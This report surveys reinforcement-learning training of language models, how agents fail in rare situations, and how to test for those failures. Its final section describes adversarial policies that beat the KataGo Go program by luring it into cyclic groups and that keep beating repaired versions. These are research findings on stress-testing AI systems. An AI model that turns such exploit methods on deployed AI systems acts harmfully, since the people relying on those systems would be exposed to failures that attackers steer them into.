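Many recent studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that does without a learned estimate of return. At each step, the model makes several attempts at the same task, typically between 4 and 16 according to Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*. A program scores each attempt, and the algorithm compares that score with the others in the group. The result is the attempt's advantage:

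A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit called clipping stops an attempt from contributing further once its probability has changed by a set proportion, such as 20%.

If one of eight attempts succeeds and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The success then has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38. With four successes, the advantages would be 1 and −1, so GRPO reinforces a lone success much more strongly. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates an advantage of 3.87 for one success in 16 attempts and points out that, when a question has only a few possible answers, the lone success may be a lucky guess, which GRPO reinforces as strongly as sound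 reasoning.

If all the attempts in a group fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the group gives no signal about the task. For a task with success probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. With p = 0.01 and G = 8, this is 0.99⁸, or about 92%.

| Success probability | Groups of 8 without a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% |
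| 0.01 | 92.3% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 43.0% |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, making 64 attempts per group instead of eight would lower the share of groups without a success from 92% to 53%, but would take eight times as much compute.

Partial credit can provide a training signal when every attempt fails, but it can also reinforce failure. Suppose failed attempts get negative scores, and a group of four scores −2, −2, −2 and −1. GRPO subtracts the group's average, −1.75, from each score, so the last attempt has a positive advantage even though it failed too. Garg and colleagues prevent this by never letting the subtracted value fall below the score of a minimally correct answer. In their tests, models trained this way on programming did better at mathematics than models trained with GRPO, and models trained this way on mathematics did better at programming.

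Training on very hard tasks can harm a model's performance even when it occasionally solves them. In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one mathematics problem at a time. The problem's difficulty made little difference to accuracy on a large test set, unless the model initially solved the problem less than 5% of the time. Training on such a problem could sharply lower test accuracy, although comparing attempts within a group reduced this risk.

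### Task frequency and success rate

How often a task comes up and how often the model solves it both affect learning. If a task accounts for one group in 1,000 and the model solves it half the time, about one group in 1,000 gives a learning signal for that task. If the model solves it only 1% of the time, about one group in 13,000 does.

GRPO partly compensates for a low success rate, because a lone success has a large advantage. But a task that rarely appears in training still contributes little to the overall gradient, as in the frequency weighting described earlier. *QoQ-Med* (2025), which describes a medical model trained on several kinds of clinical data, notes that the kinds with many examples tend to dominate training under GRPO.

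Evidence about rare solutions therefore does not show what happens to rare tasks. A model could forget unusual proofs of a theorem it often trains on without getting any worse at theorems it rarely trains on. It could also keep a wide range of solutions to common tasks and still fail at rare ones.

### The claim that supervised fine-tuning memorises

The main alternative to learning from reward is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written solutions. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compares the two on a card game and a navigation task based on real places. In the card game, the model must combine the values of four cards to reach a target number. The researchers trained models under one set of rules and tested them under another, for example with jacks, queens and kings worth 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10 each. They also changed the models'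 visual input.

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) summarises the results on four versions of the tasks. Under changed conditions, supervised fine-tuning lowered performance by 8–80%, while reinforcement learning raised it by 3–61%. Chu and colleagues first gave the reinforcement-learning models some supervised fine-tuning, which they found necessary for the output to follow the required format. They therefore compared further supervised training with reinforcement learning from the same kind of starting point.

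*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* uses "memorising" mostly to describe models that keep to the rules they were trained on, rather than models that store separate answers. Its definition explicitly excludes exact copying of training data. A model that still counts a king as 10 after the rules have changed has learned something that works for many hands of cards, including new ones. It errs by falling back on common behaviour. The experiment does not provide memorisation scores, because Chu and colleagues did not leave individual hands out of training to see whether the model needed them.

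*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* describes one possible reason for the difference. Supervised fine-tuning can be written as a policy gradient in which the reward for each written solution is inversely proportional to the probability the model gives it. Training therefore pushes the model hardest towards the text it is least likely to produce. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 6.68 to 2.48, while a version that cancelled this weighting raised it to 8.56.

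### Replies from 2026

Later studies found that supervised fine-tuning can generalise well with the right data and length of training. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) objected that the usual comparison gives the two methods unequal amounts of experience. A model trained with reinforcement learning might make eight attempts at each problem, while one trained on written solutions sees only one solution per problem.

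They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning did worse with one correct solution per problem, but came close when each problem had as many correct solutions as the reinforcement-learning run had produced, about 39,000 in all. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the run's total number of attempts, made the two methods roughly equal, perhaps because failed attempts often contain useful steps.

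The source of the solutions also mattered. The best mixture took 90% of its solutions from the model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model, and training on it generalised better than reinforcement learning itself. Copying solutions therefore does not always lead to narrow learning. But reinforcement learning had found most of those solutions, so the method still depended on the trial-and-error stage.

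Answer format may also explain some of the original gap. After fine-tuning on one solution per problem from the larger model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. Guessing would score about 10%, so the model probably often failed to give its answer in a form that could be scored.

Hou and colleagues suggest that larger data sets help by covering rare methods. They had another language model label the methods in each solution, such as a particular algebraic technique, and found 138, a few common and many rare. With more solutions per problem, the training set contained more of the rare methods. On general reasoning tests, the fine-tuned model then used these methods more often and solved more questions with them. The set of problems stayed the same, so this is evidence about rare solutions rather than rare problems. The link between rare methods and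 better generalisation is only suggestive, because a model assigned the labels and larger data sets differ in other ways too.

Whether a fine-tuned model appears to generalise can depend on how long it was trained. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had improved little on other tasks and got worse on some. After eight passes, its performance on many of those other tasks had recovered and risen above its starting point.

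The table gives accuracy after eight passes through different training sets. Countdown is an arithmetic game much like the card game that Chu and colleagues used.

| Training data | Mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same, reasoning removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
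| Mathematics, lower-quality solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on an arithmetic game improved models' performance in programming and science, presumably because the long written solutions showed habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Chu and colleagues trained models without such long reasoning. Smaller base models gained less from the same data, and some produced longer answers without becoming more accurate. The long reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

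Repeating examples helped, although one might expect it to encourage memorising. With the same number of training steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples led to a score of 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Ren and colleagues compare their models only with the base model, so they show that supervised fine-tuning can generalise, but not that it generalises as well as reinforcement learning. For vision-language models, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better and proposes to narrow the gap by filtering the supervised training data.

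Reinforcement learning does not always generalise either. Hu and colleagues raised a Llama model's accuracy on a large mathematics test from about 2% to about 40% using a single training problem, and a Qwen model also improved substantially. An OLMo model, however, learned to solve its training problem but did not improve on the test. Llama's large gain from one problem suggests that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. The game-playing agents described earlier had no such abilities and needed thousands of levels.

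Developers often use supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports mixed findings on this combination. Supervised fine-tuning seems to help the later stage mainly when the base model is weak, and an early version of the fine-tuned model can be a better starting point than the highest-scoring one. Some apparent improvements on the two-stage method came from bugs in the training software.

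### What changes inside the models

A study of the models' internal activity also supports the original claim. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models from the same base model on the same mathematics data, using supervised fine-tuning for one model in each pair and reinforcement learning for the other. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% as a base model, 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after supervised fine-tuning.

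Shi and colleagues then trained a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the models' activity as combinations of shared features. Supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced many features that the base model lacked, and these stayed largely fixed afterwards. Reinforcement learning kept most of the base model's features and gradually changed their importance.

To find the features behind generalisation, the researchers took questions that the reinforcement-learning model got right and the base model got wrong, and looked for features that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model across five different tests. They found 50 such features in one pair of models and 16 in another. Switching these features off made the reinforcement-learning models fail on 14% to 46% of those questions. Strengthening them in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of their wrong answers. The effects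 had the same direction on two tests that were not used to choose the features.

This is stronger evidence than a difference in test scores, because the researchers changed the features and observed the effect. But their choice of questions exaggerates the size of that effect. A base model that starts with every answer wrong can only improve, and random answers to four-option questions would be right a quarter of the time. Using the same training data also does not equalise experience, since reinforcement learning generates many additional attempts. The study explains how these particular models came to differ, but the results of Hou and Ren and their colleagues show that other supervised training can generalise much better.

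### Agents in familiar and unfamiliar environments

Most of this work tests models on questions that take one answer. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that take many steps. They used GRPO with eight attempts per task to train models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five environments: WebShop, the search-based quiz SearchQA, the crafting game TextCraft, the simulated household ALFWorld, and the grid world BabyAI.

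Within an environment, agents generalised well from easy tasks to hard ones. On hard WebShop tasks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 17.4 before training, 77.5 after training only on easy tasks, and 81.4 after training on hard tasks. If we treat hard WebShop tasks as the situation left out of training, the memorisation score is the difference between the last two scores, only about 4 points. In the other environments, this difference ranged from about 2 to 10 points.

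Agents gained much less in environments where they had not trained. These are the results for the larger model:

| Trained in | Score there, before → after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 → 86.5 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 31.2 → 46.1 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 → 80.9 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 → 92.0 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | 67.0 → 88.8 | −3.23 |

The average gain was about 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in other environments. For the smaller model, the figures were 51 and 3.3. Transfer was better between similar environments. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18 points, because the model had learned to search for key details instead of typing in the whole instruction.

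Training in BabyAI lowered the agent's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent had come to depend on the list. The Pong-playing agents that watched their opponent's paddle had similarly learned to rely on a detail of their training environment.

The agents forgot surprisingly little after they stopped training in an environment. After training in WebShop, the larger model trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score went from 86.5 to 86.3. Agents that trained in all five environments one after another did lose some performance in ALFWorld and SearchQA. These results suggest that a pretrained model can keep a skill through a long period without practice, but these agents had already mastered the skill, and an agent that has met a rare task only a few times has much less to retain.

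Xi and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty, not by how often they appeared in training. No published study appears to break down reinforcement learning results for language-based agents by task frequency. The closest is *DISCO Balances the Scales* (2025), which used GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter model on mixtures dominated by one subject area, but its tasks are questions with exact answers and do not involve acting in an environment. It is therefore still unclear whether language-based agents memorise rare tasks, generalise to them or fail at them.

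### A bias towards likely solutions

There is much better evidence about rare solutions. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, trained a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They measured the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, known as pass@N. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

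Suppose training raises p, the probability that the model proves a theorem in one attempt, by a fifth. If p was 50%, it rises to 60%, but the model was already almost certain to succeed at least once in 512 attempts. If p was 1/512, it stays below 0.3%, but the probability of at least one success in 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%. To do better with many attempts, the model therefore has to make rare correct proofs more likely.

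GRPO clearly improved results with up to 16 attempts, but with hundreds of attempts the trained model did worse than the original. To find out why, the researchers ranked the attempts at each of 800 training problems by their probability under the original model, then checked whether training had made the correct ones more probable. Training usually raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs but almost never that of the least likely ones. The researchers call this rank bias.

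They suspect that the bias comes from the optimiser, the procedure that turns the GRPO formula into changes in the weights, rather than from the formula itself. In the formula, raising the relative probability of a rare proof by a fifth counts as much as doing so for a common one, and it takes less probability away from other outputs. In support of this, the bias weakened when they took two or three gradient steps on each batch of attempts. The earlier steps brought likely proofs up to the clipping limit, so the later steps acted on the less likely ones.

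Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, blame sampling together with an objective that treats all correct solutions alike. A model that always gives the same correct answer earns as much as one that varies its correct answers, so nothing in the objective preserves variety. Sampling then favours whatever is already common. If one solution has a probability of 30% and another 2%, a group of eight attempts will contain the first about 94% of the time and the second about 15% of the time. On average, the ratio between their probabilities changes as follows:

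change in log(π₁/π₂) = η × A × K × (π₁ − π₂)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two probabilities, η is the step size, A is the advantage of a correct attempt and K is the number of attempts. The gap widens by itself, and it widens faster as it grows. Once a solution's probability is far below 1/K, the model almost never samples it, so the solution has little chance of recovering.

Lochab and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial problem where they could observe every probability. Even when the correct answers started out equally likely, whichever happened to be sampled more often early in training took over. Sampling alone can therefore cause the effect, but it cannot fully explain rank bias, because the unlikely proofs that He and colleagues examined had all been sampled. Their probability may have failed to rise because more frequent updates for common proofs pushed it down, or because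 of the optimiser. Giving every distinct correct solution in a group equal total weight would help separate these explanations. If rare solutions still gained less, uneven sampling within groups could not be the cause.

Hou and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning gives all correct answers almost equal probability, but they assume a model that starts without preferences and learns from the exact average reward instead of a handful of attempts. These assumptions remove the imbalance that Lochab and colleagues describe, so the two results do not contradict each other.

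### Giving rare solutions more weight

He and colleagues corrected the bias with an "unlikeliness reward", which reduces the reward for correct proofs that the model was already likely to produce. With 32 attempts, the likeliest proof receives a reward of 0.75 if it is correct, and the least likely about 0.99. Incorrect proofs still receive zero. During one pass through 9,600 theorems, the original model proved 7,707, a model training with ordinary GRPO proved 7,860, and one training with the unlikeliness reward proved 8,023. Adding a second gradient step per batch raised this to 8,065. The success rate with only one or two attempts fell slightly. The corrected versions also had a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, which helped preserve variety but was not enough on its own.

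Lochab and colleagues instead add a term to the objective that favours equal probability for all correct solutions. In a group with n correct attempts, each one gets a weight of

w = (1 − τ)/n + τ × (its share of inverse probability)

where τ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a group contains two correct attempts, one nine times as probable as the other. With τ = 0.5, the likelier one gets a weight of 0.3 and the other 0.7, whereas ordinary GRPO would give each 0.5. The table compares the two methods on five sets of mathematics problems.

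| Model | One attempt, GRPO → corrected | 64 attempts, GRPO → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% → 39.7% | 74.8% → 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% → 47.6% | 79.7% → 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% → 33.9% | 68.4% → 73.2% |

The improvement with 64 attempts appears in all three models, though some of the test sets are small. For instance, the second model's gain of 10 points on AIME 2024 means three more problems out of 30.

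These corrections assume that an attempt is either right or wrong. For graded rewards, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method in September 2026 that they call TailRL. It considers every possible reward threshold t between 0 and 1 and the probability p(t) that an attempt exceeds it. Ordinary training maximises the average reward, which equals the area under the curve of p(t). TailRL maximises the average of its logarithm:

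J = ∫₀¹ log p(t) dt

The slope of log p is 1/p, so a given increase in the probability p of passing a threshold matters more when p is small. In a group of attempts, the algorithm divides the credit for each threshold equally among the attempts that exceed it. If four attempts earn rewards of 0, 0, 0.5 and 1, the third and fourth share the credit for thresholds below 0.5, and the fourth gets all the credit above that. Their weights are 0.25 and 0.75. Subtracting the group average of 0.25 leaves the third attempt with a weight of 0, so it isn't reinforced, and the fourth with 0.5. With ordinary rewards, the third attempt would still have a positive weight of 0.125 after subtracting the average.

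With pass-or-fail rewards, the method reduces to MaxRL, an earlier method that maximises the logarithm of the success probability. This gives more weight to tasks that the model rarely solves, but not to tasks that rarely come up. The method still gets no signal from a group in which every attempt fails.

TailRL could learn even when full success was extremely rare because models earned partial credit. In one test, models had to find the shortest path through a maze and also earned credit for getting closer to the goal. Some started with a success rate of only 0.01%, so more than 99.8% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no full success. TailRL learned from these starting points, while GRPO and a similar method, RLOO, failed to learn reliably. When full success was more common at the start, the methods differed little.

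In another test, models had to click on the right part of a screen. Models trained with TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate with one attempt, but a 3-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL needed eight attempts to match what RLOO achieved with 1,024.

Training can make a common solution displace better ones, most clearly in a task where a model rewrites a program to make it faster. The reward is 0 for an incorrect program and the speed-up for a correct one, so copying the original gives a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of attempts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Models trained with GRPO or RLOO learned to copy the original. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was on average no faster than the original. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast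 as the original.

TailRL achieved this by continuing to attempt risky rewrites, so a smaller share of its programs worked. Someone who can test 1,024 programs can discard the broken ones and keep the fastest. With only one attempt, an agent trained this way would fail more often than one that had learned to copy.

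## What failures in rare situations do to reliability, and how to measure them

An agent can succeed in almost every episode and still fail many times a day. Suppose a situation comes up once in 10,000 episodes and the agent fails in 40% of them. These failures lower its average success rate by only 0.004 percentage points (0.0001 × 0.4), and a test of 1,000 ordinary episodes has about a 90% chance of missing the situation. But if the agent runs a million episodes a day, it will encounter the situation about 100 times and fail in about 40 of them.

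### The cost of each failure

Some failures do far more harm than others. The expected harm per episode is

H = q₁f₁k₁ + q₂f₂k₂ + q₃f₃k₃ + …

where q is the frequency of a situation, f is the agent's failure rate there, and k is the average cost of a failure. Suppose the agent also fails in 1% of ordinary episodes, at a cost of 1 each, while each failure in the rare situation costs 1,000. Ordinary failures then add 0.01 to the expected harm and rare ones add 0.04. The rare situation accounts for only one failure in 250 but for four-fifths of the harm. Halving the ordinary failure rate would raise average success by half a percentage point and cut harm by 10%. Halving the rare failure rate would barely change average success but would cut harm by 40%.

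Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also calculate risk for language-based agents as the probability that an agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity when it does. They keep this figure out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide the harm from an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

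### Robustness

This report calls an agent robust if, in each situation that matters, its failure rate stays below a limit that depends on the harm a failure would do. The agent in the example succeeds about 99% of the time but is not robust, because it fails too often in one situation where failure does serious harm. A robust agent may even have a lower average return, for instance if it slows down at every roadworks site.

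Researchers also use "robust" for agents that resist small changes in their input. Rabanser and colleagues use it for agents that perform just as well when someone rewords an instruction, renames a data field or makes a tool fail. This kind of robustness is useful, but it is different from behaving acceptably. For example, a car that ignores a police officer's hand signals in every kind of light is unaffected by changes in lighting, but its behaviour is unacceptable every time.

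Acceptable behaviour can be hard to specify. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether this is correct depends on how much it endangers other people. The paper therefore proposes estimating a probability instead of proving that the car is always correct. This is the probability that, in normal traffic, a measure such as the time left before a collision falls below a safe threshold.

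### How many trials a rare failure takes

If an agent fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. An agent therefore has to get through about 300 trials without failing to bring this bound down to 1%.

If a situation comes up once in 10,000 episodes, a tester needs about 3 million ordinary episodes to observe it 300 times. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% in that situation has only a 22% chance of getting through all 300 encounters without failing. After a single failure, the tester needs about 470 encounters in total to reach the same bound on the failure rate. If testers can start episodes directly in the rare situation, 300 episodes are enough, provided the starting conditions resemble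 those the agent would meet on its own.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) shows that finding rare failures by random testing can take hundreds of thousands of episodes, even in simulation. After learning to stand, a simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Having a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall would take more than 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent had used in training.

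Testing on roads is harder still. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the rate for human drivers at about one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, a company would have to drive it about 300 million miles without a death. A major software change could force the company to start again.

Each test of a language model provides more information, because testers can measure how likely a query is to produce a harmful answer even if the model didn't give one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at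 least as high. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries in actual use. If users ask about things that the test left out, the forecast may be wrong.

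### Scoring rare groups and reweighting tests

The simplest alternative to random testing is to score groups of rare situations separately, as Chan and colleagues did with the rarest fifth. But someone has to define the groups, and an agent with a good score on icy roads might still fail on icy bridges.

Importance sampling estimates the overall failure rate from a test that includes rare situations much more often than normal. To correct for this, each result gets a weight:

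w = normal frequency / frequency in the test

Suppose the agent fails only in the situation that comes up once in 10,000 episodes, and that testers run 1,000 episodes, half of them in this situation. Each rare episode has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and each ordinary one a weight of 0.9999/0.5 = 1.9998. If the agent fails in 200 of the 500 rare episodes and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is

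(200 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.00004

This is the correct rate. A random test of the same size would find an average of only 0.04 failures.

The estimate is unstable if the agent also fails where the testers did not expect it to. One failure in an ordinary episode would add about 0.002 to the estimate, 50 times its original value. If the test leaves out a situation, failures there can't affect the estimate.

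Uesato and colleagues prove that the most precise estimate of the overall failure probability comes from testing each starting condition in proportion to its normal frequency multiplied by the square root of its failure probability. If two conditions are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to end in failure, it should therefore be tested ten times as often. The tester doesn't know these probabilities beforehand and has to estimate them.

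Importance sampling also becomes harder as the number of variables grows. Suppose that changing the frequencies of one variable, such as the weather, doubles the average squared weight. Changing 20 independent variables in this way multiplies it by about a million, and a few results can then dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng note that most such tests of automated cars have therefore covered only short scenes with few moving objects.

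Researchers can reweight a language model's possible answers to a fixed prompt. In a test of harmful answers, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that 1,000 samples per query gave estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples for most queries. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen many times if more than a billion people run agents continuously. Its method searches for a sampling distribution that makes all forms of the failure more likely by a similar factor, which keeps the weights stable. Neither estimate covers prompts that the testers never tried.

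### Learning where to look

Testers who want examples of failures can train a network to predict the probability that the agent will fail from a given starting condition, such as the humanoid's initial posture. But an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes provides almost no examples to train the network on. Uesato and colleagues solved this by using records from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. The tester draws many starting conditions at random, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

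| Simulated task | Random testing | Learned search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes |
| Humanoid standing without falling | 110,000 episodes | 33 episodes |

These are median results for the expected number of episodes before the first failure. For the humanoid, testing time fell from about three days to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the network. The predictions also improved importance sampling. Estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000.

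The search relies on the finished agent failing in ways similar to its weaker versions. If the last stage of training introduced a new kind of failure, the search might never find it. Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search that reran the starting conditions in which the agent had failed during training. This was often faster than random testing, but for one humanoid agent it found no failures, although the agent still fell from other starting conditions. This would happen if the agent had memorised a response to each past failure. An agent that passes a test of its past failures may therefore not have learned to avoid similar ones.

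### Succeeding every time

Language-based agents often behave differently when they repeat the same task, so a single success is weak evidence of reliability. Researchers measure the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k attempts, written pass^k. For a task with success probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all succeed is pᵏ, and pass^k is the average of this over all tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes capability, measured by average success on one attempt, from reliability, measured by success on every attempt.

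The measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt but only 25% in all eight attempts. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have completed only 2% of them in all eight attempts. It must therefore have been very reliable on some tasks and much less reliable on others.

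Newer agents have the same problem on harder tasks. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, with 20 attempts at each. A program checked whether the agent had made the right changes to the company's records and no others. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of single attempts but completed only 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times. The gap between the two models was therefore about 9 points on single attempts and about 30 points when all 20 had to succeed. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time.

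How often models encountered similar tasks in training might explain some of the differences in success between tasks. On average, the 14 models that Li and colleagues tested but did not train succeeded in 58.8% of attempts at retail tasks and 33.2% at car insurance tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that models are more familiar with standard shopping procedures. But the insurance agents also had to follow a set of rules more than twice as long as the retail agents' rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of familiarity.

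Running an agent on the same task repeatedly measures its consistency, which is only part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's probability of success. Two agents with the same average success can therefore score differently: one that always solves half its tasks and always fails the other half scores 1, while one that solves every task half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that accuracy had improved much more than overall reliability.

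After 20 successes in a row, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 14%, which is weak evidence when a failure would be serious. The results also apply only to the tasks in the test. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that their relevance to actual use depends on how closely the test resembles that use.

| Method | What it estimates or finds | What it can miss |
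|---|---|---|
| Separate scores for rare groups | Failure rate in each group | Groups nobody defined and rarer cases within a group |
| Importance sampling | Overall failure rate from fewer trials | Failures in situations that the test includes seldom or never |
| Learned search | Examples of failure | Failures unlike those of weaker agents |
| Repeated trials | Consistency on each task | Situations outside the set of tasks |

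### Situations that nobody has listed

All four methods need some description of what the agent might meet, such as a list of groups, a simulator or a set of tasks. A driving simulator that contains no police officers can't test how the car responds to their hand signals, however we sample from it.

If 50 episodes in a log of 100,000 are each the only one of its kind, the Good–Turing estimate is that about 0.05% of future episodes will be of a kind missing from the log, or about 500 a day at a million episodes a day. The estimate requires people to sort the log into the right kinds, and it does not predict how the agent will act in new kinds of episode.

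Another approach is to watch for signs of failure while the agent runs. The Oxford research group OATML found that agents could act perfectly in training levels and still run into lava in new ones. In CoinRun, the group trained five agents and compared their estimates of future return. Disagreement between the estimates helped predict whether the character was about to die, so that a person could take over. It helped most when the agents had trained on only ten levels and the prediction was for the next step, and less with 200 training levels or predictions ten steps ahead. A jump into lava can take about five steps, and the character cannot change course in mid-air, so a warning on the last step would come too late.

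A language-based agent can instead state how confident it is, but its average confidence can match its success rate without indicating which attempts failed. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' average confidence had moved closer to their success rates. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, however, the models' confidence had not become noticeably better at distinguishing failed attempts from successful ones, and for some of the newest models it had become worse.

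### Superhuman Go programs and cyclic groups

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. It learned almost entirely by reinforcement learning, from games against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search examines how the game might continue. Training adjusts the network to match the moves the search rates highly and the results of the games.

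Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo's search made 4,096 evaluations per move, more than it needs to beat the best human players. With 10 million evaluations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. It wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones (a cyclic group) and then capturing the ring. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, so this estimate can't be used to predict the loss.

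People can use the same trick. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games without help from a computer. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. These positions hardly affected KataGo's results in normal play, but an opponent who knows the trick can aim for one in every game. The frequency of a situation in the formula for expected harm can therefore rise sharply once someone benefits from the failure.

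In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08% of games started from cyclic positions. This stopped the original adversary, but when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the repaired program.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo with more of this training and tried two other repairs. First, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Second, they trained a new Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small overlapping patches.

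| Program | Evaluations per move | Games lost to a retrained or new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table won by capturing cyclic groups. Another adversary exploited a different weakness in the December 2023 version, which needlessly gave away two stones. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo was limited to 512 evaluations per move. The repairs did make attacks harder. The adversary that beat KataGo 81% of the time after the nine rounds won only 4% of games when KataGo made 4,096 evaluations per move. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the repaired program.

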